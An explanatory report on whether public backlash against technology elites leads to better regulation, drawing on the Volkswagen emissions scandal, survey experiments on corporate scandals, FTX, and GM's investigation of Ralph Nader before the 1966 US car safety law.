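# How public backlash against technology elites has reshaped technology regulation

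## What is a backlash against a technology elite, and how can its results be judged?

Governments often write new rules for a technology after the public has turned against the people behind it. One example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal. On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the German carmaker of violating the Clean Air Act. Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Four months after the accusation, the European Commission proposed a stricter system for approving cars, which EU governments adopted in May 2018. Under the new system, each country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it newly registered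 the year before, and the Commission can fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*.

It is hard to establish whether anger at Volkswagen produced the rules and whether the rules did any good. The same questions arise for car safety in the 1960s, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, social media, ride-hailing and now artificial intelligence.

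A technology elite here means the executives, investors, scientists and officials who develop or promote a technology and have unusual influence over its rules. It can include a physicist on a government commission as well as a billionaire founder. A backlash is a rapid, broad turn of public opinion or organised action against a technology or its promoters that puts pressure on lawmakers. Some political scientists use the word more narrowly. In *Conceptualising backlash politics*, Alter and Zürn (2020) count a movement as a backlash only if it aims to return society to an earlier state. A driver who wanted Volkswagen punished had no such aim, so the broader definition suits technology better.

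Much of a backlash's force comes from salience, which is how much voters care about an issue rather than which side they take. Someone may favour strict car testing for twenty years and never think about it when voting. Political scientists call such views "latent opinion" and use "quiet politics" to describe policymaking on issues that voters ignore.

### Four kinds of conduct

Perceived manipulation is the public's belief, true or not, that an elite hid risks, disguised its campaigning, evaded rules or bought influence. A remedy for one of these acts may do nothing about another.

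Hiding a risk means withholding or playing down what one knows about it. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper gave Grossmann (2026) the example of the oil company Exxon. Exxon's scientists produced good forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s, but the company later argued in its lobbying that the science was uncertain.

In disguised campaigning, the elite conceals its own part in the argument. The best-known form is astroturfing, in which an interest group pays for a campaign and presents it as a spontaneous movement of citizens. Ghostwriting laws is a similar tactic. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote a privacy bill for Virginia and gave it to a legislator, who copied it and introduced it.

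Volkswagen's software is a plain case of evading rules, though it hid a risk as well; one act can easily be both.

Openly outspending opponents differs from the other kinds of conduct because it is usually legal and there may be no secret to expose. Culpepper said that while the EU was debating its privacy law in 2013, Google had more lobbyists on the bill than the Commission had staff. In American elections, the usual instrument is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Anger at such spending depends on a belief that the money bought something, which is much harder to demonstrate than the presence of a line of code in a diesel engine. Even a good safety standard does not change the spending.

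A mistaken belief in manipulation can still change the law. The white trails behind aircraft are condensation, but some Americans think they contain chemicals meant to control the weather, or even people's minds. In 2025 Florida banned the release of substances to modify the weather, by votes of 28 to 9 in the Senate and 82 to 28 in the House (Florida Senate, 2025). The state's environmental agency must now track and investigate residents' complaints, as Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis signs controversial chemtrails legislation* reported, and public airports lose state funding if they fail to file monthly reports on aircraft equipped for weather modification. Not every supporter shared these beliefs. The governor backed the ban but not the theories about mind control, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the bill's sponsor said that she wanted to "separate fact from fiction". But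 the ban also covers real experiments in cooling the climate, and Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* argues against such bans for that reason.

### What sets off a reaction

Exposed conduct is only one possible trigger for a backlash, since an accident such as a gas leak can frighten people even if nobody lied. Carpenter and Sin (2007) observe in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars routinely trace new regulatory laws to "crises", "tragedies" or "scandals", and that these events vary a great deal. Their examples include Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the birth defects that the sedative thalidomide caused over several years. The first two might serve as focusing events, which are sudden events that put a problem on the political agenda. Thalidomide perhaps would not, because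 its harm came to light slowly.

Economic loss can have the same effect, as it did after the financial crisis of 2008, and so can a rival industry. Taxi owners had reason to want limits on ride-hailing however Uber's managers behaved. Economists use the term "Baptists and bootleggers" for coalitions in which one partner supplies the moral message and the other has money at stake.

Real cases mix these triggers because each tends to bring on the next. An accident leads to an inquiry, and the inquiry turns up documents. Culpepper told Grossmann that public anger over the financial crisis had lost some of its focus by 2010, when a Senate committee published internal emails in which Goldman Sachs staff disparaged investments the bank was selling to its own clients. Within days, he said, Republican opposition to the Dodd-Frank banking reform crumbled. On this account the emails mattered, but the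 public had already lived through a crash, so it is unclear how much of the law to attribute to each.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a further complication. Opponents of nuclear power constantly cite the accident at Fukushima. That may be because the accident turned people against reactors, or because people who already disliked reactors found it useful to cite. The author could not separate the two effects.

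### Five tests for the rules

A new law is evidence that a backlash had political force. Whether it helped anyone is another matter, and five tests bear on it.

1. Less harm: do fewer people die, fall ill or lose money? Tighter controls on American coal plants pass. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites estimates that annual deaths from the respiratory illness they cause fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010.
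2. Acceptable cost: is the gain worth what people give up, including useful things that never arrive? Ethical standards that grew partly out of public anger at early medical experiments discourage trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, and AI Impacts suggests that such trials might have brought Covid vaccines more than a month sooner.
3. Fit to the hazard: does the rule address what actually does the damage? Europe's laboratory tests missed what Volkswagen's cars emitted on the road, so the new checks include emissions in real driving.
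4. A capable and independent regulator: can somebody enforce the rule, and want to? Before the European reform, as Luxinnovation's *European Commission tightens rules for safer and cleaner cars* explains, national authorities alone certified cars and policed their makers; now the Commission can test cars too.
5. Durability: does the rule outlast the anger? In 2018 the US government freed more banks from parts of Dodd-Frank, among them Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

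Each of these is harder to apply than a one-line example suggests. Counting deaths works well for common harms but badly for rare disasters. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats nuclear power as a success of risk management, but concedes that a few decades with few deaths may be too short a time to prove it. Costs are also easy to overlook. Aizenman (2009), in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation*, argues that a crisis can lead to excessive rules because the people who would bear the cost have too little say in the decision. He also describes the opposite error, in which a run of quiet years persuades the public that the danger was small and support for costly rules falls.

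It is hardest to fit a law to a hazard when one name covers many different activities. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists "genetically modified organisms" and "artificial intelligence" among the labels that lump together activities with quite different hazards. A law that targets such a label may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, and researchers may get around it, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning.

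A regulator with ample powers can still fail the fourth test through regulatory capture, which means serving the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribes and donations are the obvious routes to capture. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) describes a subtler one, in which intense lobbying leads officials to adopt the industry's views.

Finally, a rule's durability is good only if the rule is worth keeping. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) summarises a dispute on this point between the law professors Roberta Romano and John Coffee. Coffee maintains that laws passed in a crisis reflect the public interest. Romano replies that they do not always do so, and she favours sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. A rule may also disappear through preemption, when a higher level of government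 overrides the rules of a lower one. A weak federal privacy law that cancelled state laws would eliminate the strictest of them, though a strong one would raise the standard in states that have little protection.

People get the first test wrong most often, because they count harm only in the regulated industry. Substitution harm occurs when a restriction moves people to a more dangerous alternative, such as coal in place of nuclear power. Suppose a product kills 10 people a year, and legislators ban it. Its users all switch to an older product, and this extra use kills 30 people a year. Official figures for the banned product correctly show 10 lives saved a year, but the country as a whole has 30 − 10 = 20 more deaths a year than before, or 200 over a decade. If only a third of the users had switched and the rest had gone without, the extra use would have killed 10 people a year, and the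 ban would have left total deaths unchanged. Whether a ban reduces deaths therefore depends on what people do instead, which the text of the ban does not determine.

Regulators have little incentive to look for those 30 deaths because, as AI Impacts points out, the public blames them when something they approved goes wrong but rarely when they block something that would have helped.

### What the evidence cannot show

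The effect of a backlash is hard to judge because nobody can observe the rules that would have been made without it. This counterfactual problem is serious in the Volkswagen case. The European Commission had concluded in 2013, two years before the scandal, that the approval system needed better surveillance and clearer recall procedures. According to the Commission statement that Luxinnovation republished, it was already reviewing the law when the news broke, and then decided that reform had to go further. In Greens/EFA's *Car industry regulation*, the Green politician Bas Eickhout complained that the flaws had been common knowledge for years and that it took a scandal to get anyone to act. The two accounts are compatible. Some reform was probably coming, and the scandal probably made it bigger and perhaps quicker.

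Something similar happened in 1937, when more than 100 Americans died after taking a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Congress passed a new drug law the next year. But Ballentine (1981) notes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that legislators had settled most of their disagreements before the deaths and that the bill had merely stalled; the disaster "hastened" it. If, say, Congress would otherwise have passed much the same law in 1940, the disaster deserves credit for two years of protection, not for everything the law has done since.

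Even large samples can leave it unclear whether new rules reduce misconduct. Hail and colleagues collected 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 regulations from 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, mostly concerning accounting and investor protection. Scandals tended to precede new rules, but new rules also tended to precede further scandals, and the study found no evidence that the rules curbed misconduct. One explanation they offer is that a new rule lets officials recognise as wrongdoing what had previously passed without comment. Injuries and deaths are better measures in this respect, because a new rule doesn't change what counts as a road death.

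Selection is another problem, because people remember the scandals that changed something and forget those that didn't. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), in *Recalibrating risk*, acknowledge that they studied crises after which regulation typically did change. They name others that perhaps produced little, including Hurricane Katrina and American mass shootings, and note that the US acid rain programme of 1990 came without a crisis. Taeku Lee, who wrote a book on corporate scandals with Culpepper, told Grossmann that the effect of all scandals pooled together "might not be that big". Lee and Culpepper's own examples of scandals that failed to bring change include the one at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Americans of both parties agreed that its founder was guilty of fraud but disagreed about whether lax regulation had anything to do with it.

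Some allegations never become scandals because the press is too busy or unwilling to cover them. Karpf, in *Book Review*, thinks this is getting worse as billionaires buy news organisations and social networks. If he is right, we can't safely use the exposures of the 1960s to predict how often exposure will happen now.

Cars, nuclear power, genetically modified crops, social media and ride-hailing are subject to the same selection bias, because they were chosen for comparison on the basis that the reaction to each was large and left a long record. Variation within the cases partly helps, since Uber's tactics, for example, worked in some places and failed in others. The five cases can show that a sequence of events is possible, and a single case can refute a claim that something always happens. But even studied in great detail, they cannot establish how often exposed misconduct leads to regulation,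 or how much of the resulting law the misconduct explains, because cases with smaller reactions or shorter records are missing.

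## Why does exposed misconduct make people want more regulation?

An experiment can isolate whether hearing about misconduct changes what people want, which a historical case cannot do. Researchers randomly assign some people to read about a scandal and others to read something dull, then ask both groups the same questions. Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee have run such experiments for years with various co-authors, and in *Billionaire Backlash* (2026) they use the results to explain how corporate scandals lead to reform. Their explanation starts with quiet lobbying and ends with a new law, but the experiments test only the middle part.

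### From quiet politics to a new law

Few voters know how much capital a bank must hold or how long a website may keep their data, but the companies affected track these rules closely. A legislator who sides with the companies gains allies and risks almost nothing, because hardly anyone will vote on the issue. In such quiet politics, business usually wins even if most people, when asked, would prefer the stricter rule.

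Latent opinion can upset this arrangement. The political scientist V. O. Key argued in 1961 that it was about the only kind of opinion that makes governments anxious. Lee explained to Grossmann that politicians can read ordinary opinion from polls and know what activists and interest groups will demand, but can't tell what would rouse everybody else.

Scandal is one thing that may make people want more regulation. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, define a scandal as a transgression that somebody reveals and the press then covers intensively, driven by public disapproval. They treat it as a kind of focusing event, which stretches the term. Thomas Birkland, whose definition most scholars use, had disasters in mind. He required that the harm fall on a particular place or community and that officials and the public learn of it at the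 same time. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler drop both conditions, since Goldman Sachs knew that the market was collapsing well before the public did. Their looser definition is reasonable, but it makes it easier to find a focusing event behind almost any law once the law has passed.

When misconduct is exposed, people learn about a subject they had ignored, and a technical dispute becomes a story with a villain. Their anger makes the issue more prominent, so a legislator who sides with the company now risks losing votes. Culpepper told Kempf (2026), in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy*, that people mostly hold the underlying views already, though a scandal also helps them combine scattered complaints they could not have connected before.

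However, turning public anger into a bill takes what political scientists call a policy entrepreneur, someone who has been promoting a particular proposal, often for years, and uses the opportunity when it comes.

Culpepper and Lee developed the theory from the Goldman Sachs hearing of 2010. In April of that year, the Dodd-Frank bill was stuck in the Senate, where Republicans were using the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators hold up a vote, to extract concessions. Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired an investigations subcommittee that could demand documents. Culpepper told Grossmann that Goldman handed over two million emails, assuming nobody would get through them. Levin's staff read them and found the disparaging emails, including one about a "shitty deal".

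On 27 April Levin questioned Goldman executives for 11 hours. He asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, how he felt when he read such messages, and Viniar replied that it was very unfortunate to have that on email. The filibuster collapsed, and the bill became law within three months, as Prospect's *A right good scandal* (2026) recounts. The review quotes the book's observation that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the bill's substance, but opposing it had become more politically damaging.

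The hearing also gave the public a villain in Goldman's chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein. Culpepper and Lee's *The Art of the Shitty Deal* reports a 2016 survey experiment in which some participants read articles that presented him as the face of banking. These participants felt more hostile, blamed banks more for the crisis and wanted more regulation of markets than the control group did.

### One article about Facebook

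The 2026 study by Culpepper, Lee and Shandler is the fullest test of the links from revelation to salience. They surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in two waves in March 2023, and 3,986 completed both. The first wave recorded participants' views on regulating technology companies, their politics and their trust in institutions. Ten days later, the researchers invited them back and randomly assigned each to read one of two articles. One described how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the private information of up to 87 million Facebook users. The other was a neutral piece about the business of a familiar retailer, such as Office Depot in the United States or Carrefour in France.

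Participants then rated four statements on a five-point scale. Two of these mentioned drawbacks of regulation: fewer inventions like the iPhone, and less freedom to publish. This makes the answers more informative than if participants had only been asked whether companies should behave better.

The Facebook article raised support for regulation in all four countries, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. These averages would result if about a third of American readers and a tenth of British readers moved up one step on the scale and the rest did not change. The effect on salience was larger, at 0.44 points across the four countries, and left-wing and right-wing readers reacted about equally.

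The study reports these estimates with 90% confidence intervals. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The more common 95% interval is wider, so it is more likely to include zero. For example, if an effect of 0.10 had a standard error (the usual measure of sampling noise) of 0.055, the 90% interval would run from 0.01 to 0.19, but the 95% interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.21 and so include zero. Using a 90% interval is defensible here because the researchers predicted in advance that the effect would be positive, and they report that the results also hold at 95%.

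Among centrists and conservatives who read the Facebook article, the share who strongly supported regulation (an average score above 4) rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% after it. Among progressives, it rose from 53% to 63%. These figures compare the same readers before and after, without comparing them to a control group, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice in a fortnight or from that week's news. Culpepper and colleagues describe the result as majority support across the political spectrum, though strong support among centrists and conservatives reached only 50%.

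As the theory predicts, the article raised anger by 1.58 points, and in the researchers' statistical model anger accounted for more than 99% of the article's effect on support for regulation. The model assumes that nothing else causes both anger and support for regulation. Random assignment can't guarantee this, because it determined only who read the article. People who care about privacy, for example, may be quicker both to take offence and to want a law, which would make anger look like the cause of their support even if concern for privacy caused both. The results do contradict the rival explanation that scandals merely stir up people who already hate technology companies, since the article had a larger effect on readers with little initial anger at those companies (0.32 points) than on readers with a lot of it (0.13 points).

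Reading one article in a survey is also unlike living through a scandal. Everyone in the treatment group read the whole story, without a defence from Facebook or a competing account, and answered questions straight afterwards. They said how likely they were to sign petitions or join protests, but nobody checked whether they did. Even these stated intentions rose clearly only in Germany and the United States. The article also mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability, so some readers may have been angrier about that than about how the data was handled. On the other hand, the scandal was five years old and many participants must have already known about it, so the effect was probably smaller than fresh news would have produced.

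### Six countries and their banks

A single scandal might have unusual features, so in *Banklash* (2024), Culpepper, Jung and Lee used a different bank's misconduct in each of six countries: Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Roughly 17,500 of the panel's 27,673 people took part in the first experiment, in early 2020.

Readers got either a plain account of their country's scandal or one of four other versions, which added comments from a left-wing party, added comments from a right-wing party, described the cosy relations between banks and regulators, or told the story through a victim. All five versions raised support for bank regulation by between 0.10 and 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. Lee told Grossmann that, as a former organiser, he had firmly expected the victim's story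 to have a larger effect. A flattering article about the bank's chief executive, which ended with an argument favourable to banks, had no significant effect.

A follow-up a few months later used a different bank and a different scandal in each country. The effect appeared again, but at 0.06 points it was about half as large as in the first experiment. Results also varied by country. Australia and France showed a clear effect both times, Germany and the United States only in the first experiment, Britain only in the second, and Switzerland in neither. The researchers suggest that the heated election campaign of September 2020 explains the missing American effect. That may be right, but they had not predicted it.

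The Swiss result is more informative because it was consistent. On a nine-point scale of trust in big banks, the most common answer in Switzerland was 5, compared with 1 in each of the other five countries. Swiss respondents may have had less resentment for a scandal to activate, which would fit the theory that scandals work mainly on views people already hold.

### When the villain belongs to a party

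The results so far come from companies that few people associate with a political party, but Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a prominent donor to the Democrats. Culpepper, Lee and their co-authors had already recorded the political attitudes of a panel of Americans when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Within weeks, they surveyed 2,036 of them again, and about two-thirds could identify the scandal as one that had been in the news.

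Democrats who knew about the FTX scandal supported crypto regulation more than Democrats who did not, by 0.19 points on a five-point scale. Among Republicans, those who knew about it were 0.21 points less supportive than those who did not.

In the spring of 2023, the researchers also ran an experiment in which 968 other Americans read either an article on FTX or a neutral one. The FTX article raised Republicans' support for regulation by 0.23 points but did not change Democrats' support, reversing the earlier pattern.

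The most likely explanation is what people had read. In the experiment, everyone got the same text, with no newspaper's name on it, and it mentioned both Bankman-Fried's secret diversion of customers' money and the weakness of the rules. Panel members had learned about FTX from news sources they chose themselves. Culpepper told Grossmann that right-leaning outlets focused on moral failure and the donations, while left-leaning ones described an unregulated market. People's explanations matched the coverage they had seen. According to Prospect, 42% of Democrats who had heard about FTX from a left-leaning source blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 12% of Republicans who had heard about it from a right-leaning one. Right-leaning people who got the story from left-leaning media fell in between.

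Other explanations could account for part of this. Democrats in the experiment started with an average score of 4.18 out of 5, which left them little room to rise. The panel compared people who had noticed the scandal with people who hadn't, but those who had noticed were richer and followed the news more closely. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for any they hadn't measured.

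A politically active chief executive changes the result by giving one side a reason to treat the misconduct as one person's wrongdoing. To people who blame the losses on a crooked donor to the other party, the remedy is to jail him, and a new law seems unnecessary. *Banklash* found that articles with party comments raised support for regulation as much as the article without them, but in every country except Switzerland, the left-wing and right-wing parties in those articles endorsed virtually the same policy. Politicians can evidently comment on a scandal without weakening its effect. The effect seems to weaken when the culprit belongs to one political camp or when the parties disagree about the remedy.

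The same can happen when the subject is already partisan, regardless of who committed the misconduct. Culpepper and Lee borrow a distinction between hard issues, which people have to think through, and easy ones, on which they react instinctively or follow their party. Bank regulation was a hard issue in 2010, but climate change had become an easy one in the United States by 2015, when journalists revealed what Exxon's scientists had known. In a later experiment, British, French and German readers of that story wanted more climate regulation and cared more about the issue. Culpepper told Grossmann that American Democrats also wanted more regulation but American Republicans did not, and that neither group came to care more about the issue.

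### Why distrust leads people to the state

It is odd that people angry at a company would want more regulation from a government they may trust no more than they trust the company. In the Facebook study, the readers who came to care more about the issue started with less trust in government than the others. One possible explanation comes from an economic model.

Aghion, Algan and colleagues compared up to 57 countries in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010). Countries required more steps to open a business where more people said one can't be too careful in dealing with others. This distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries. The same pattern held for distrust of companies and civil servants. People in low-trust countries also wanted more state control of the economy, even when they knew their officials were corrupt.

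In the model, families decide whether to raise their children to be "civic", meaning considerate towards strangers. Some people later start businesses. Civic owners do no harm, but uncivic owners pollute or sell shoddy goods, and the harm to others exceeds the value of what their businesses produce. Voters can't tell the two kinds apart in advance, so they choose between letting anyone start a business and requiring everyone to get an official's permission. Uncivic officials give permission in exchange for bribes.

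A made-up example shows why voters might accept such an official. Suppose 100 people want to open businesses, each business produces goods worth 50, and each uncivic owner does damage worth 200. If 10 of the owners are uncivic, open entry yields 5,000 in goods and 2,000 in damage, a net gain of 3,000. If 40 are uncivic, the damage rises to 8,000 and the country loses 3,000. In that second case, a corrupt official who blocks half the applicants more or less at random and takes bribes from the rest would cut the loss to 1,500. The bribes don't change this total because they only transfer money from the owners to the official. Voters who expect few uncivic owners will therefore want open entry, but those who expect many can rationally prefer a corrupt regulator to none.

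In the model, distrust and regulation also reinforce each other. Distrust leads to more regulation, and families who expect heavy regulation and corruption see little point in raising their children to be civic-minded, so the distrust persists. A country can therefore settle into one of two stable states, either trusting and lightly regulated or distrustful and heavily regulated.

Aghion and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with distrust causing regulation, but not as proof. The correlation between the two disappears among poor countries. They attribute this partly to former socialist states, which had removed many controls while trust was still low and so had not yet settled into either high trust with light regulation or low trust with heavy regulation. A nation's lasting distrust of strangers also differs from brief anger at one bank. *Banklash* partly bridges this gap.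 It found that people who trusted banks one point less on the nine-point scale supported regulation by 0.16 points more, slightly above the effect of reading about a scandal. But the rules in Aghion and colleagues' data mostly make it harder to open a business or fire a worker. If distrust makes people want almost any kind of control, their demand is a poor guide to which control would suit the hazard.

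Trust is also easier to destroy than to build, the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993). Accidents and lies are more noticeable than a year of safe operation because they are definite events that make the news. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more credible. Once they distrust an organisation, they tend to avoid it or interpret whatever it does in the worst light, so they rarely meet evidence that might change their minds. Slovic saw these reactions as a side effect of participatory democracy, rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality. The *Banklash* experiment fits his account, since the flattering article about a bank didn't change readers' support for regulation, although the experiment didn't measure trust.

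Later work has narrowed the claim. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) used two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, to test whether people's initial trust persists after they receive new information. If it does, a company with a good reputation can survive a scandal that would ruin a distrusted one. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* argues that Slovic took his evidence from nuclear power, which many people would not accept at all, so any bad news about it was bound to damage trust. It also distinguishes confidence, which rests on a record of performance and breaks easily, from social trust, which rests on shared values and is more resilient. By that distinction, a faulty product mainly damages confidence, while deliberate concealment might do more harm because it suggests that the company never shared the public's values.

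### Does the support last, and does it become law?

None of the experiments shows that an article's effect lasts beyond the survey. The Facebook study had no follow-up survey, and *Banklash* resurveyed its participants some months later only to show them new articles. The best evidence on duration comes from the FTX panel, where the partisan pattern was still present in March 2023, four months after the bankruptcy. But the story had been in the news for weeks by then, with an arrest and congressional hearings, so the panel is weak evidence of how long the effect of a single exposure lasts. Anger probably fades without new revelations, as anger over the financial crisis had before Levin's hearing.

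On law, the theory relies heavily on Dodd-Frank, whose passage can also be explained in other ways. The New Republic's *A Wasted Crisis?* reviews three books on the act and, as it describes them, none gives Levin's hearing a leading role. The journalist Robert Kaiser attributes the law to patient bargaining. Barney Frank, who steered it through the House, expected little from public opinion on such a complex subject. He won over the small banks by limiting a new consumer agency's supervision of them and by shifting more than $1 billion a year in fees onto the big ones. The political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal emphasise the Senate vote count. The bill needed 60 votes, so its sponsors had to write something that Scott Brown, a moderate Republican, would accept.

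Surveys had shown broad support for reining in Wall Street since the crisis began, long before Goldman's emails became public, so public opinion alone had not been enough to move the bill. That fits Culpepper and Lee's argument that the hearing made opposing the bill politically riskier, but it is harder to argue that the hearing decided what the law contained. On the Senate floor, an amendment to break up the largest banks lost by almost two to one. Culpepper credits the scandal with tougher limits on banks' trading with their own money, but The New Republic calls the version that passed watered down. The finance industry spent around $750 million on lobbying in 2009 and 2010, while a coalition of consumer groups announced that it would raise $5 million. The hearing probably explains why the bill moved in late April, but the bargaining and the need for 60 votes explain more of what was in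 it.

Having a regulatory proposal ready when misconduct is exposed seems to matter a great deal. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies obtained people's data from technology companies. A privacy bill was already before the European Parliament, slowed by more than 3,000 amendments. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, promoted it as Europe's answer to Snowden, and Parliament passed it the following March with only 10 votes against. The Obama administration had no bill ready. Culpepper told Grossmann that by the time it produced one, consultation with the technology companies had removed most of the bill's substance, and it failed. The comparison is imperfect because the American government had done the spying and had its own reasons to avoid the subject.

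FTX led to no comparable law, and existing statutes were enough to convict its founder. Prospect's reviewer suspects that this is now the normal outcome, noting that the book's most compelling examples are at least ten years old and that partisan media have since made it harder for a country to agree on what any event means. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in 2018, is a partial exception. The FTX experiment also counts somewhat against the reviewer's pessimism, since Republicans who read a full account came to want more regulation, although most of them had heard a different account outside the experiment.

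## Did General Motors's investigation of Ralph Nader lead to safer cars?

The scandal over General Motors's investigation of Ralph Nader probably made the United States' first general car safety law stricter, but Congress would probably have passed some law without it. In March 1966 General Motors (GM), then the world's most profitable company, admitted hiring detectives to investigate Nader, a lawyer who criticised its cars. The safety law followed in September. Like the Goldman Sachs hearing of 2010, the scandal involved an embarrassed executive, a Senate subcommittee and a bill already before Congress.

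Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out on 30 November 1965. Carmakers usually blamed crash deaths on bad driving, but Nader argued that drivers will always make mistakes, and that manufacturers knew how to build cars that would let people survive those mistakes but cared more about styling. His first chapter attacked GM's Chevrolet Corvair, which he said could go out of control and roll over.

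GM already faced lawsuits over the Corvair when it paid $6,700, through a law firm, to have Vincent Gillen, a former FBI agent, investigate Nader. Gillen told his staff to look into Nader's politics, friends, sex life, drinking and drug use. They pretended to be vetting him for a job and contacted almost 60 of his friends and relatives, according to Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*. They followed him around Washington in the week before he testified to Senator Abraham Ribicoff's subcommittee on 10 February 1966, and guards threw them out of the Senate Office Building. Nader said two women had tried to lure him into compromising situations, which Gillen denied.

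Journalists exposed the investigation in early March. On 9 March GM admitted to a "routine investigation" of whether Nader was working for the people suing it, but denied harassing him. Ribicoff suspected GM of trying to intimidate a witness and summoned its president, James Roche, who appeared on 22 March before a packed room and a national television audience. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024), Roche said he had not known about the investigation but took responsibility and apologised to Nader. Nader's book had attracted little attention at first, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022), but the publicity made it a bestseller.

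GM's snooping on Nader made it look like a company with something to hide, although spying on a critic is different from hiding a risk. The snooping also made it easier to believe Nader's charge that the industry campaigned through organizations that appeared independent. He pointed to the President's Committee for Traffic Safety, where two senior officials worked in government offices and gave orders to civil servants, while car and insurance groups paid most of the two officials' salaries. He also accused the National Safety Council, a private body that compiled the country's accident statistics, of serving the industry. The council replied that carmakers employed only 13 of its 201 board members and that the car and related industries supplied about 6% of its income.

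### What Congress would have done anyway

Road deaths had risen from 38,091 in 1961 to about 49,000 in 1965. Americans were driving more, but deaths per 100 million miles had also risen, from 5.2 in 1961 to 5.6 in 1964.

Doctors and engineers had been working on car safety since the 1950s. They distinguished the crash from the "second collision", in which a person's body hits the inside of the car. Seat belts, padding and a collapsible steering column can make the second collision survivable, whatever caused the crash. The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory and an insurance company built prototype safety cars based on this idea in 1957 and 1961. In Congress, Representative Kenneth Roberts gave such researchers a public hearing, and in August 1964 his bill requiring safety features in cars bought by the federal government became law.

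Ribicoff's hearings opened in March 1965, eight months before Nader's book came out, and Nader was an unpaid adviser to them. In January 1966 President Lyndon Johnson indicated that he would propose a national safety law. The Washington Post endorsed federal design standards on 1 February, and Johnson sent Congress his bill on 2 March, a week before GM admitted investigating Nader.

Car safety was already on the agenda before the scandal, but the bill became much tougher after it. Johnson had asked only that the government be allowed, not required, to set safety standards, and none would have applied before the 1970 models. The final Act required the government to issue its first standards by 31 January 1967, for the 1968 models. According to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, the Senate passed its version 76 to 0 and the House passed its own 371 to 0.

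The timing makes it hard to give the scandal all the credit. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported that senators were already complaining that the bill was too weak when hearings on it opened on 16 March, after GM's admission but before Roche's apology. On 2 February, Ribicoff had already dismissed an earlier highway safety law as "a pious statement" because it did not penalise states that ignored it.

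The scandal's larger effect was probably to weaken the industry's bargaining position. Carmakers offered to police themselves, and later proposed that the government work through an existing commission of the states. The Justice Department warned that this would delay new safety devices, and the Senate rejected the industry's amendments. Nobody in either chamber voted no, even though, by the Senate's count, one American worker in six depended on the car industry. Unanimous votes can exaggerate agreement, because opponents of a popular bill have little reason to record a losing vote. Still, Nader seems to have been about right when he told the Academy of Achievement that the exposure outraged some members of Congress and "helped the legislation".

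The government later estimated that the standards saved 3,333 lives between 1968 and 1974. If each year's savings had come two years later, the total by the end of 1974 would have been 1,784. By this rough calculation, the earlier start may have saved about 1,550 lives over that period. The scandal's effect was smaller than this if Ribicoff would have won an earlier date anyway, and larger if officials with discretionary powers would have hesitated to use them.

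The scandal did not show that Nader was right about the Corvair. A federal report a few years later largely cleared the car, according to The New Republic's *Nader and the Corvair*. But Congress had based its law on the researchers' broader argument about surviving crashes, which did not depend on any one model.

### How many lives the standards saved

The Act created an agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Johnson nominated a public health doctor, William Haddon, to run it. The agency's main power was to set performance standards, which specify how well a car must protect people and leave the design to the manufacturer. It could also act on defects in cars already sold, and manufacturers had to notify owners of those defects.

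Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) give the agency's latest estimate in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards). They calculate that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. They attribute 552,174 of these, or 64%, to the standards and the rest to features that carmakers fitted voluntarily.

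How many lives the law saved depends on what carmakers would have done without it. Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) examines a 2004 agency study of 18 life-saving passenger-car technologies, each with a corresponding standard. Carmakers had introduced all 18 before the standard required them, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when the standard took effect. Yet the agency attributed only about 14% of the lives saved to voluntary improvements. The 2024 figure is higher, at 36%, though the two studies cover different years.

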